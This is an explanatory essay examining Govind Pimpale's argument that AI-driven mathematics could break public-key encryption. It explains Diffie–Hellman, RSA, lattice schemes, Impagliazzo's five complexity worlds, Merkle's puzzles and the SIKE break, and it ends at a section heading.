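# Govind Pimpale's argument that AI-powered mathematics could end public-key encryption

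## What does the essay argue, and how does public-key encryption work?

Govind Pimpale argues in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, that AI systems skilled in mathematics might break public-key encryption and that now is the time to build a substitute. Pimpale uses "public-key encryption" to mean any method by which two strangers agree on a secret key over a channel that others can read. Secure web pages, virtual private networks and messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp depend on it.

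Pimpale is a research fellow in AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The foundation's biographical page, *Govind Pimpale*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from UCLA and two earlier jobs, one as an AI evaluations researcher and the other at a startup developing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which AI models learn by trial and error. His experience is in AI rather than cryptography, and he relies on it in the essay to argue that AI will progress further. The foundation listed the essay among its commentaries on the same day, under the same title, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), with the first two paragraphs and a link to the rest. According to its *About us* page, the foundation generally takes no institutional positions, so the listing is not an endorsement.

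The essay opens with three pieces of recent AI mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). On 1 August, the date Quanta Magazine gives, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model made all ten, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The day before Pimpale's essay came out, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a machine-checked proof by an unreleased model that the standard equations of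 fluid motion can break down in finite time.

Pimpale concedes that such results change little in daily life, because most famous open problems are far from any practical application. The main exception is the security of public-key encryption.

### The argument in seven steps

1. The security of public-key encryption rests on unproved assumptions. Every scheme needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and nobody has proved that the operations in use are hard to undo. One such assumption has already failed in part: in 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer, if anyone builds a large enough one, could efficiently factor large numbers.

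2. Only a few highly structured problems support public-key encryption, and several schemes have fallen. Pimpale points to SIKE and McEliece, two candidates for post-quantum cryptography (schemes that run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist quantum computers as well) on which researchers have published attacks. Perhaps these failures have a common cause: any structure clean enough for strangers to agree on a secret may also be clean enough for an eavesdropper to recover it. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Minicrypt to a world of that kind, in which other cryptography works and public-key encryption does not.

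3. AI is improving fast at mathematics and at cryptanalysis, the craft of breaking ciphers. Pimpale expects this to continue because an attack is easy to check (it recovers the key or it does not), which gives AI labs a clear training signal. Labs can also weaken a cipher to make exercises of rising difficulty, and AI models can follow up every lead in a field that Pimpale puts at only a few thousand active researchers. The essay's evidence includes attacks by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simplified version of the cipher AES and on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, neither of which put users at immediate risk, according to Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems*.

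4. A general break is therefore a real possibility, and so is a run of separate breaks too frequent to repair. Pimpale cites an estimate from NIST, the US standards agency, that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to reach general use. If attacks arrive faster than that, people end up relying on broken schemes even though a sound one may exist somewhere.

5. Symmetric encryption, hashes and digital signatures would survive. Software companies could still sign their updates, and cryptocurrencies would still function. End-to-end encryption between strangers would be over.

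6. Intermediaries and governments would gain power. Somebody would have to hand out keys, and whoever did so could read the traffic or be ordered to decrypt it. An intelligence agency that learned of a break might also tell no one, in which case the public would go on using encryption that no longer protected it.

7. Engineers should build a substitute now, namely a standard system for distributing keys through several trusted intermediaries in different countries. If public-key encryption holds up, nobody need ever switch the system on.

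Pimpale is not equally confident in all seven claims. Pimpale treats as settled that the assumptions lack proof, that few mathematical structures are suitable, that symmetric tools would survive a general break, and that a single intermediary could read its users' messages. Pimpale is more cautious about the central prediction, writing that AI "appears to have a real shot" at a general break and that the reader "shouldn't discount" the possibility. Early in the essay, such results are "likely to be withheld", but later a lab that found one "may be sworn to secrecy". The recommendation is also qualified with "may" and "probably". Pimpale gives no number for the chance of a break. The argument is for precaution, and it can succeed even if a break is unlikely, provided that the chance is large enough, and the substitute cheap and safe enough, to justify building the substitute early.

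The fourth step also combines two different claims. The first is that a general break is possible, which would require a result covering every scheme anyone could devise. Pimpale grants that this is much harder than breaking one algorithm. The second is that attackers could find flaws in individual algorithms faster than engineers can replace the deployed ones, which requires no such result. Evidence for the second claim is easier to find, but the problem it describes is also easier to address, by replacing algorithms faster.

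### What a browser does when it opens a page

A secure web page relies on four cryptographic tools. One of them, symmetric encryption, protects the content. The sender scrambles a message with a secret key, and the receiver unscrambles it with the same key. The main example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The difficulty is getting the key to both parties beforehand.

Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, called this the key distribution problem and calculated that n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs who may want to talk privately. A thousand users form 499,500 pairs. Nobody can arrange that many keys by courier in advance, and two firms doing business for the first time will not wait for a key to arrive by post. Diffie and Hellman had considered a starlike network that needed no new cryptography, but it was less secure and less convenient. Pimpale's trusted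 intermediaries would bring back a similar layout.

Key agreement removes the need for the courier. Each party keeps one value private and sends the other a public value derived from it. Each then combines its own private value with the public value it received, and both get the same key. Pimpale calls this process public-key encryption.

A digital signature is a tag that shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. Only the holder of a private key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A hash function, which needs no key, condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

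When a browser opens an HTTPS page, the browser and the website first exchange public values and compute a shared secret. The website then signs a hash of the messages so far. The browser checks that signature with the site's public key, which comes in a certificate signed by an outside authority. Both sides run the shared secret through a hash function to produce keys for a symmetric cipher such as AES, which encrypts everything after that, including passwords. Pimpale simplifies this by describing one public key used both to check signatures and to agree on the secret. In current practice, the site uses a long-lived key for signatures, and both sides generate fresh values for each connection's key agreement.

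Without the signature, key agreement would stop only an attacker who listens. An attacker who could also alter traffic might pose as the website to the browser and as the browser to the website, run a separate exchange with each, and read everything they sent. In *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978), Rivest, Shamir and Adleman addressed a version of this danger by proposing a public directory of keys. Each user would learn the directory's own key at one in-person meeting, and the directory's manager would then sign each entry sent out. Today's certificates follow much the same principle. A dishonest manager could vouch for a false key but would never hold the users' private keys, whereas the intermediaries in Pimpale's substitute would create the session keys themselves.

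### Diffie–Hellman in small numbers

Diffie and Hellman published their key agreement method in 1976. In *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, Young works through it with numbers small enough to check by hand. Two people, conventionally called Alice and Bob, openly agree on the prime p = 23 and the base g = 5. The arithmetic is "modulo 23", which means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder.

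1. Alice picks a secret, a = 6. She computes 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves the remainder 8, and sends 8 to Bob.
2. Bob picks a secret, b = 15. He computes 5¹⁵, which leaves 19, and sends 19 to Alice.
3. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the power of her own secret: 19⁶ leaves 2.
4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of his: 8¹⁵ leaves 2.

The shared key is 2. The two results have to match, because Alice has computed (5¹⁵)⁶ and Bob (5⁶)¹⁵, and both are 5⁹⁰.

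An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. She could compute the key if she knew Alice's exponent, the x for which 5ˣ leaves the remainder 8. Mathematicians call finding x the discrete logarithm problem. With a prime as small as 23, she can list the remainders of the powers of 5, which run 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, and stop at the sixth. But the remainders jump around, so a remainder close to 8 doesn't mean the exponent is close to Alice's, and with a large prime the list is far too long to write out. She needs only the key, not the exponent. Multiplying the two public values, 8 and 19, doesn't produce the key, because the product corresponds to 5²¹ and leaves 14. For well-chosen numbers, nobody has published a substantially better way to get the key than finding one of the exponents.

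Young describes a prime of around 300 digits and secrets of at least 100 digits as realistic, and says that finding the key with the best known algorithm would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. That estimate now looks too optimistic. In 2015, researchers concluded that very well-funded attackers, such as some countries' security services, could probably compromise many of the exchanges then in use. The recommended minimum is now a prime of 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Many websites instead run the same exchange using points on an elliptic curve, which gives comparable protection with much shorter numbers.

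### RSA

RSA, named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner of a key picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. The owner keeps a second exponent, d, secret, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message M, a sender computes Mᵉ modulo n, and the owner recovers M by raising the result to the power d modulo n. With the toy primes 3 and 11, n is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20, so e = 3 and d = 7 work because 3 × 7 = 21. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 and then d = 7. For real use, Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each. They also suggested sending a symmetric key as the first message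 and encrypting later messages with a standard cipher, so RSA also counts as public-key encryption in Pimpale's sense.

Pimpale calls RSA, from 1977, the first practical public-key encryption algorithm available to the public. Diffie–Hellman, from 1976, has a better claim to being first under the essay's own definition.

RSA uses the same pair of exponents for signatures. The owner raises a message to the secret power d, and anyone can undo the operation with the public power e. A method for factoring n would therefore let an attacker forge RSA signatures as well as read RSA messages. This qualifies Pimpale's fifth step. Signatures would still be possible without public-key encryption, because cryptographers can build them from hash functions alone, but many of the signatures now in use would have to be replaced.

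### Efficient attacks, bits of security and recorded traffic

Much of the essay depends on what "efficient" means. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. RSA encryption is efficient in this sense. Rivest and colleagues showed that the time per block grows no faster than the cube of the number of digits in n, so doubling the digits multiplies the time by at most eight. Searching through every possible secret is not efficient, because each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. For a 100-digit secret in Diffie–Hellman, Alice can compute her public value by repeated squaring in roughly 660 multiplications or fewer, while an eavesdropper who tries exponents one at a time may have to try up to 10¹⁰⁰ exponents. Faster attacks exist, which is why real keys have to be so long.

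Cryptographers measure a scheme's security in bits. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, and 128 bits means about 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps. The security level can be much lower than the key length. A 2,048-bit RSA key gives only about 112 bits of security, because factoring methods are far faster than brute-force search, whereas a 128-bit AES key gives close to the full 128. These figures reflect only the best published attack, so a new idea can suddenly lower them.

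An attack can greatly reduce a scheme's bits of security without being efficient. The attack on HAWK roughly halves them but still takes exponential time, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, and in theory larger keys would restore the margin but make the scheme slower. Larger keys would not help against an efficient algorithm for factoring or for discrete logarithms, because the attacker's work would grow at roughly the same pace as the user's and no key of practical length would be long enough. Pimpale's general break involves an efficient algorithm of this kind. News reports tend to use the word "broken" for both kinds of attack.

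An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once someone can break the key agreement, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Pimpale writes that intelligence agencies are widely believed to be doing this already. A recording of an HTTPS session contains the public values from the key agreement and the data encrypted with AES. Anyone who later computes the shared secret from those public values can derive the AES keys and read the whole session without breaking AES itself. Browsers use fresh values for each connection, which protects old sessions if a thief steals the website's long-lived key, but not if someone finds a mathematical break of the key agreement.

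Signatures do not carry this risk in the same way, because a forger in 2040 cannot deceive a browser that finished its check in 2026. A key exchange has to stay secure for as long as the contents need to stay private, which for a medical record may be decades. A replacement introduced after the encryption is broken protects only what people send from then on, and the same would be true of Pimpale's intermediaries if they were introduced that late.

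## Why is the security of public-key encryption unproved?

Nobody has proved any public-key scheme secure, and a proof would have to settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, because attempts to solve many NP problems efficiently have all failed, but nobody has proved it.

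Codebreaking belongs to NP because a guess is easy to check. *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) explains that anyone who has the encryption method can encrypt a guess at the message and compare the result with the intercepted text. In the Diffie–Hellman example, finding the exponent behind Alice's 8 takes a search, but checking the answer 6 takes one calculation. If P equals NP, the search is efficient too. More generally, for any function f that is easy to compute, finding an x that produces a given output y is a problem in NP, so P = NP would make every such function easy to reverse (Kabanets and Andrews, *Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*, 2011). A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, so if even one exists, P and NP are different.

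Key agreement would also fail if P equals NP, whatever mathematics it used. *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (Impagliazzo and Rudich, 1990) gives a short argument. Eve, the eavesdropper, reads the messages between Alice and Bob and picks at random one of the private calculations that Alice could have made to produce her side of them. If P equals NP, Eve can do this efficiently. Nothing Bob has seen distinguishes Alice's real calculation from the one Eve picked, so Eve arrives at Bob's key exactly as often as Alice does.

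"Efficiently" has its technical meaning from complexity theory here. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of n bits counts as efficient, even though it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of only ten bits. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) cautions about the rumours of late November 2026 that even if P = NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how fast the resulting algorithms ran.

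### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

Even a proof that P and NP differ would not prove that public-key encryption is secure. It would mean that, for at least one problem in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be so rare that they never come up in practice. Because users generate their keys at random, encryption is secure only if nearly all keys are hard to break.

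Only a minority of whole numbers are hard to factor. Half are even, so anyone can find the factor 2. RSA works only because users can produce hard-to-factor numbers on demand by multiplying two large primes.

The hard problems must also come with answers, because a key's owner needs the answer to decrypt messages. RSA users start with the answer, the two primes, and build the problem from it.

Public-key encryption also needs a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes a one-way function easy to reverse. In RSA, the trapdoor is the secret exponent. AES has no trapdoor, so two people can use it only if they already share a key. Impagliazzo (1995) wrote in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that every key agreement protocol known at the time used trapdoor functions, openly or implicitly.

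### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Minicrypt comes from that paper, in which Impagliazzo described and named five worlds, all compatible with what researchers had proved. To compare them, he used a well-known anecdote in which a schoolteacher told a class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss gave the answer at once. In Impagliazzo's version, the teacher is called Professor Grouse and wants revenge. He looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class afterwards.

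In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something close enough to it holds. Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because if he can show the class that an answer is right, Gauss can turn the method of checking into a method of solving. Computers could find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down. Codes would be as easy to break as to design, and computers could tell people apart only by physical measurements, not by passwords or any other information.

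In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to think up a problem that would take Gauss a day to solve, and a year to find one that would take him a month. Such problems are no use for security, because making a key would take honest users about as much effort as breaking it would take an attacker, and attackers are usually willing to put in far more effort than users.

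Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Hard problems are easy to generate there, but one-way functions don't exist, so nobody can generate a hard problem along with its solution. If a program turned random bits into problems with known answers, anyone could work backwards from a problem to the random bits, then find the answer the same way the program's designer would. Grouse can give Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve it either. People in Pessiland would have neither the fast algorithms of Algorithmica nor any cryptography.

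In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. Grouse can pick a secret x, compute f(x), and challenge the class to find an input that gives the same result, knowing an answer that Gauss can't find. People who already share a short key can use it to protect any amount of later traffic, and digital signatures work too. But two people who have never shared anything can't agree on a secret key over a public channel. Impagliazzo and Pimpale both define public-key cryptography as the ability to do this.

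In Cryptomania, Grouse and his favourite pupil can hold a conversation in front of the whole class and end up sharing a problem whose answer they both know but Gauss, who heard every word, does not. With trapdoor functions, groups of people could also hold secret ballots online or issue anonymous digital cash. Impagliazzo thought this world the closest to ours, since RSA was secure as far as anyone knew, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He saw no theoretical reason for factoring or discrete logarithms to be hard. People believed they were hard because nobody had found a good method in twenty years of looking, but the known methods had improved enormously in that time.

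Impagliazzo simplified his five worlds by ignoring exact running times and assuming that if an algorithm exists, the inhabitants know it. Real people might live in Minicrypt and use public-key encryption safely for centuries because nobody had found the attack. If an AI system found one, we would learn more about the world we were already in, not move to a different one.

In AI Frontiers, Pimpale summarises the worlds accurately in outline but wrongly says that encryption "is not possible" in Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland. Those three worlds rule out encryption with a short key, which is nearly all the encryption that anyone uses, but the one-time pad still works. Suppose that Alice and Bob share a random secret digit, 6, and Alice wants to send a 9. She adds the two, drops the ten and sends 5. Eve sees the 5, but the message could be any digit. It would be 5 if the key was 0, 4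 if it was 1, and so on through ten equally likely cases, so even unlimited computing power would not help her. However, the key has to be random, as long as everything the two will ever send, and never reused, and somebody has to deliver it securely beforehand. Schneier (2018), in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, calls one-time pads unusable outside specialised niches.

Pimpale also credits Impagliazzo with first raising the idea that strangers can't agree on a secret in public, but the idea is older. Barak and Mahmoody (2008) point out in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* that it was the accepted wisdom before the 1970s, and Diffie, Hellman and Ralph Merkle had to argue against it.

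### Many one-way functions, few trapdoors

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, either. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) gives an example of what can happen when people trust a cipher because they know of no attack. In 1868 Charles Dodgson, known as Lewis Carroll, declared the Vigenère cipher unbreakable after three centuries of failed attempts to break it. But Friedrich Kasiski, a German officer, had published a way to break it five years earlier, in a book that few people noticed.

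The same article reports that Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass reduced the question of whether one-way functions exist to a single problem, computing a certain version of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which measures how random the string is. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if this version is hard to compute, in a specific sense, and don't exist if it is easy. Researchers still don't know whether the problem is hard.

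Symmetric encryption is also unproved, but Pimpale trusts it more because there are so many ways to build it. Almost any function that scrambles its input thoroughly seems hard to reverse, and it would be very surprising if one trick reversed them all. He sees no such variety in public-key encryption.

The most careful treatment of this claim is *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, a 2017 survey by the complexity theorist Boaz Barak. The candidates for one-way functions include ciphers such as AES, hash functions, random circuits and several problems from different parts of mathematics. One of these problems starts with a random network in which any two people know each other with probability one half. Someone then secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. Building the network is quick, but finding the hidden group seems to be hard if it is small enough,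 and nobody has published an efficient method for groups whose size grows more slowly than the square root of the population.

Designers can also make a cipher safer by adding rounds of scrambling. AES uses 10 to 14 rounds, depending on the key length. Barak notes that a designer who accepted a hundredfold loss of speed, with 1,000 rounds instead of 10, would have a much easier job.

Public-key encryption has a much narrower range. Barak sorts the well-studied schemes into two families. One relies on factoring and discrete logarithms and includes RSA, Diffie–Hellman and the elliptic-curve versions. The other relies on error-correcting codes and on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

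Diffie–Hellman shows the structure that Pimpale worries about. Alice and Bob reach the same key because (5¹⁵)⁶ and (5⁶)¹⁵ are equal. If they had used a function that merely scrambled its input, their results would not match. But an attacker can also try to exploit this structure. The methods that factor large numbers much faster than trial and error depend on algebraic structure, and so does Shor's quantum algorithm.

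Lattice schemes hide their structure by adding small errors. Oded Regev's scheme, which Barak describes, shows this most clearly, and it can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose Alice's secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 101. She publishes the pairs (20, 40), (33, 28) and (58, 4). In each pair, the second number is 7 times the first plus a small error. The errors are 1, −1 and 2, in that order.

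1. Bob wants to send Alice a single bit, 0 or 1. He adds the first and third pairs and subtracts the second, which gives (45, 16).
2. To send 0 he leaves the result alone. To send 1 he adds 50, about half of 101, to the second number, which gives (45, 66).
3. Alice multiplies 45 by her secret, which leaves the remainder 12, and subtracts that from Bob's second number. She gets 4 or 54. The first is close to 0 and the second is close to 50, so she can read the bit.

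In practice the secret is a list of hundreds of numbers. Without the errors, an attacker could find the whole list by the method schoolchildren learn for simultaneous equations, but each step of that method magnifies the errors until the answer is unrecoverable. The errors have to be small, though, or Alice couldn't recover the bit either. Barak suspects that any weakness would come from this limit on their size.

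The standards add more structure for speed. ML-KEM, the US post-quantum standard for key establishment, uses lattices with an extra algebraic symmetry that shortens keys and speeds up arithmetic. Anthropic's AI-generated results of 30 November 2026 lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. This fits the argument from structure, but it concerns only how much structure lattices have, and the results did not break the unstructured schemes.

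Both families also rest on problems for which a "no" answer has a short proof, as a "yes" does. For example, someone can prove that a number has a factor below 1,000 by stating the factor, or that it has none by listing all its prime factors. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems NP ∩ coNP. An efficient method for the whole class would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and, as Barak explains, every lattice scheme known in 2017, though there is no sign that it would break many of the one-way function candidates. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but it is the nearest thing in the theory to Pimpale's suggestion that one piece of mathematics could break public-key encryption and leave symmetric encryption intact.

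Pimpale supports the contrast with a quotation from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who imagined aliens with enough mathematical theory to break all encryption algorithms. Pimpale omits Schneier's next sentence, "To us, today, this is ridiculous," but quotes the rest accurately. Schneier regards public-key cryptography as number theory and therefore open to attack by better mathematicians, and symmetric cryptography as a muddle that designers can always make more muddled. His example is a version of AES with 128 rounds and a 512-bit key. The omission makes Schneier seem to take the aliens more seriously than he did, but it doesn't distort his view that public-key cryptography is weaker.

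Schneier was writing about quantum computers, and he expected the post-quantum schemes to last for decades. He acknowledged that encryption based on number theory might prove "a temporary detour". But his list of what would then remain includes code-based cryptography, which is one of the sources of public-key encryption, so the future he described was not quite Minicrypt.

The cryptographer Matthew Green reached a similar position in July 2026, after Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES. He thinks that more intelligence will not easily break symmetric ciphers, which their designers make messy on purpose. For public-key encryption, people have found only a handful of suitable mathematical objects, and too few researchers have studied even the old ones to be certain that no good attacks remain. Green is more optimistic than Pimpale because the world is replacing its public-key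 algorithms anyway. Unless every hard problem turns out to be breakable, he thinks this is an excellent time for AI to become good at finding the weak ones.

Pimpale, Schneier, Green and Barak therefore agree on the contrast, but they are all looking at the same short list of schemes, so their agreement isn't four separate pieces of evidence.

The list could be short for other reasons. Barak imagines a history in which a mathematician named Dieter Chor finds a fast way to factor and to compute discrete logarithms in December 1977, months after RSA became public. Scientists might then have decided that public-key encryption was too good to be true and treated every later proposal as broken until proved otherwise. We have no strong evidence that Chor's algorithm doesn't exist, so present confidence in public-key encryption may be partly an accident of history. But scientists in Chor's world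 could also have been too pessimistic, because they would have given up on lattices without having any attack on them.

Barak lists several further proposals outside the mainstream, some of them only loosely related to the two families, and says nobody knows whether other sources of public-key encryption exist. No theory connects structure with weakness, either. Barak is drawn to the view that problems are hard unless they have a structural reason to be easy, but every clean version he knows of labels as hard some problem that a clever algorithm solves. Pimpale proposes that any structure that lets strangers communicate secretly also lets an eavesdropper break the encryption, which is a stronger claim of the same kind and is unproved.

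### Can one-way functions do the job alone?

If cryptographers could build public-key encryption from any one-way function, they wouldn't need to worry about rare structure. Minicrypt would then be impossible, since any world with one-way functions would also have public-key encryption. Cryptographers had already built signatures and much else from any one-way function, but they kept failing to build key agreement. In the late 1980s, Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich found out why.

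Impagliazzo and Rudich gave Alice, Bob and Eve access to a "black box" that computes a random permutation. All three can put in a number and read the result, but they can't look inside. The box is an ideal one-way function. If P = NP, factoring, lattices and every other source of difficulty are ruled out, so Alice and Bob can rely only on the box. Impagliazzo and Rudich assumed that P = NP and proved that Eve can then break any key agreement protocol.

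Eve's attack works because Alice and Bob can share a secret only if both have put the same number into the box. After each message, Eve imagines an Alice or a Bob who could have sent it, works out which numbers that person would have put in, and tries those numbers in the real box. After many repetitions, she will very likely have tried every number that Alice and Bob have in common, including the one that gives them their key. If they use the box n times, Eve needs to use it about n⁶ log n times, which is a lot but still counts as efficient.

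Anyone who proved a protocol of this kind secure would therefore also have proved that P ≠ NP. This barrier covers only constructions that treat the one-way function as a black box. A construction that uses the function's code might avoid it, and Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one in cryptography that did, a scheme for proving identity. Barak describes another possible way around the barrier, which goes back to Diffie and Hellman. It starts with a symmetric cipher that has the key built in, rewrites the program so that nobody can extract the key, and publishes the result as a public key. In 2013, researchers proposed a way to do a weaker form of this rewriting, which is enough to turn one-way functions into public-key encryption. But an attack on lattices would have broken many of the versions that existed when Barak wrote.

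Impagliazzo and Rudich's theorem explains why nobody has managed to rule out Minicrypt, but it doesn't make it more likely that we live there. It also isn't evidence against the schemes in use, because Diffie–Hellman and ML-KEM rely on particular mathematical problems that may be hard for reasons specific to those problems.

### Merkle's puzzles

Even strangers can get some security in Minicrypt. Merkle proposed a method of key agreement in 1974 and published a version in 1978, which Barak and Mahmoody describe. Alice sends Bob n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a different secret. Bob picks one at random, solves it, and sends back a hash of its secret, which tells Alice which puzzle he chose. Eve doesn't know which one it was, so she has to solve puzzles until she finds it. This takes her about n² steps, while Alice and Bob each need only about n.

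With n at one million, Alice and Bob take a million steps each and Eve takes about a trillion. On computers that do a billion steps a second, they need a thousandth of a second and she needs 17 minutes. With n at one billion, they need a second each and Eve needs about 10¹⁸ steps, or 32 years. But an agency with a million such computers would finish in 17 minutes, and Alice would have to send a billion puzzles to set up one conversation, or 32 gigabytes if each takes 32 bytes. The scheme would offer about 60 bits of security, while a common target is 128. To reach 128 bits, n would have to be 2⁶⁴, and Alice and Bob would need nearly 600 years each.

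The gap widens as computers improve, as Merkle argued. Going from a million puzzles to a billion raises Eve's disadvantage from a factor of a million to a factor of a billion.

The attack by Impagliazzo and Rudich left open whether a cleverer protocol could do much better with the same ingredients. Their theorem did not exclude one that took 10⁹ steps to run and 10⁵⁴ to break, which would be good enough for many purposes. Barak and Mahmoody ruled this out in the random-oracle model, in which everyone has black-box access to a random function and only the number of uses counts. They proved that Eve can always succeed with about n² uses, so Merkle's student project was the best possible of its kind, up to a constant factor. It does worse against a quantum computer, since a quantum search would find the key in about n steps, though later researchers designed variants that keep part of the gap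 between the work of running the protocol and the work of breaking it.

So "impossible" in Minicrypt means that strangers can't gain an overwhelming advantage over an eavesdropper, though they might still have a modest one. Barak and Mahmoody suggest that people could turn to schemes like Merkle's if the algebraic ones were broken, but judging by the figures above, such schemes would be slow and use a lot of computing resources.

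### What would show that we live in Minicrypt?

Pimpale sees the failures of proposed schemes such as SIKE as a possible sign that public-key encryption can't exist. Such failures can reasonably lower our confidence that it can, especially if the attacks have something in common, but they can't prove it impossible. Even if attackers broke RSA, Diffie–Hellman and every known lattice and code scheme, someone might still propose a new one. Ruling out all possible schemes would require a theorem.

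According to Impagliazzo, proving that we live in Minicrypt would require showing that no efficient algorithm reverses some particular one-way function, and showing how to break every possible key agreement protocol. The first part would prove that P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo could not see how anyone would begin the second, because he knew of no neat description of what all such protocols have in common.

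A mathematician or an AI system might achieve the second part without the first, and this would be the general break that Pimpale has in mind. It would rule out Cryptomania but wouldn't show which of the other four worlds we live in. For example, a proof that P = NP would break every key agreement protocol, but it would also break symmetric encryption. Pimpale's claim that symmetric tools would survive a general break therefore depends on how the break worked. The variety of one-way functions is a good reason to expect these tools to survive, but it doesn't prove that they would.

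Defenders of public-key encryption face the same obstacle. To establish that we live in Cryptomania, they would have to prove that at least one scheme is secure. Secure key agreement implies that one-way functions exist, so such a proof would also settle P versus NP. Until someone settles that question, neither side can prove its case, and both have to rely on the record of attacks.

Key size may matter more to people who use encryption than which world they live in. Barak considers an advance on lattices that falls well short of a general break but forces users to square the length of their public keys. A theorist would call that a modest change, but a protocol designed for thousand-bit keys can't simply switch to million-bit keys. Barak suggests that key exchange might require so many resources that people would share keys with only a few large companies and governments, and smaller firms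 would have to route their traffic through them. That is close to the concentration of power that Pimpale fears from Minicrypt, and it could happen even if public-key encryption is possible.

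## How often have public-key schemes been broken?

Pimpale writes that the field of post-quantum encryption is "littered with broken algorithms", and the best available count supports him. In 2017, 69 submissions entered the first round of NIST's contest to choose post-quantum standards. In *The McEliece cryptosystem*, Bernstein (2025) reports that researchers had broken 33 of them (48%) by March 2025. Some of the attacks finish in seconds. The count includes signature schemes as well as encryption. Bernstein also has a stake in the comparison, because he is on the team behind Classic McEliece, one of the schemes still unbroken at the time.

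But "broken" can mean very different things. In a total break, an attacker with ordinary computers can recover keys of the size people use. Other attacks only reduce a scheme's margin of safety, or need a quantum computer that nobody has built. Some announced breaks turn out to be wrong. SIKE and McEliece, the two main examples in the essay, are much less alike than Pimpale suggests.

### SIKE: a total break

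SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) uses isogenies, a kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. Alice and Bob each follow a secret chain of these maps, publish the curve it leads to, and use the other's curve to reach a shared result. In July 2022 NIST approved four post-quantum algorithms and kept four more, including SIKE, for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core and earned a $50,000 prize, as CNews reported in *Хваленый алгоритм защиты от атак квантовых компьютеров бесполезен* (2022).

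They used old mathematics, including a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 and tools that Everett Howe, Franck Leprévost and Bjorn Poonen published in 2000. The protocol underneath SIKE dates from 2011, so the main mathematics behind the attack was in print before the scheme existed. Cryptographers had studied the scheme for years without connecting it to this earlier work.

SIKE is also the best single piece of evidence for the link Pimpale draws between structure and weakness. Isogenies don't combine as neatly as the powers in Diffie–Hellman, so each side had to publish extra points on its curve to let the other finish the calculation, and the attack relied on those points. Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland whom CNews quotes, said they had always been the protocol's weak spot. The attack doesn't work on isogeny schemes that publish no such points.

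Pimpale is right that SIKE was broken in an hour on an ordinary PC. But he writes that it had "initially passed NIST tests", which makes it sound as if NIST had certified the scheme, when NIST had only kept it on a list for more study. NIST's contest was open to everyone, and NIST published the algorithms and encouraged outsiders to attack them (Naked Security, *Post-quantum cryptography*, 2022). Such a contest is meant to find fatal flaws before standardisation, although this one took nearly five years to find, which is a long time for a flaw so serious.

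### Shor's algorithm: a break without a machine to run it

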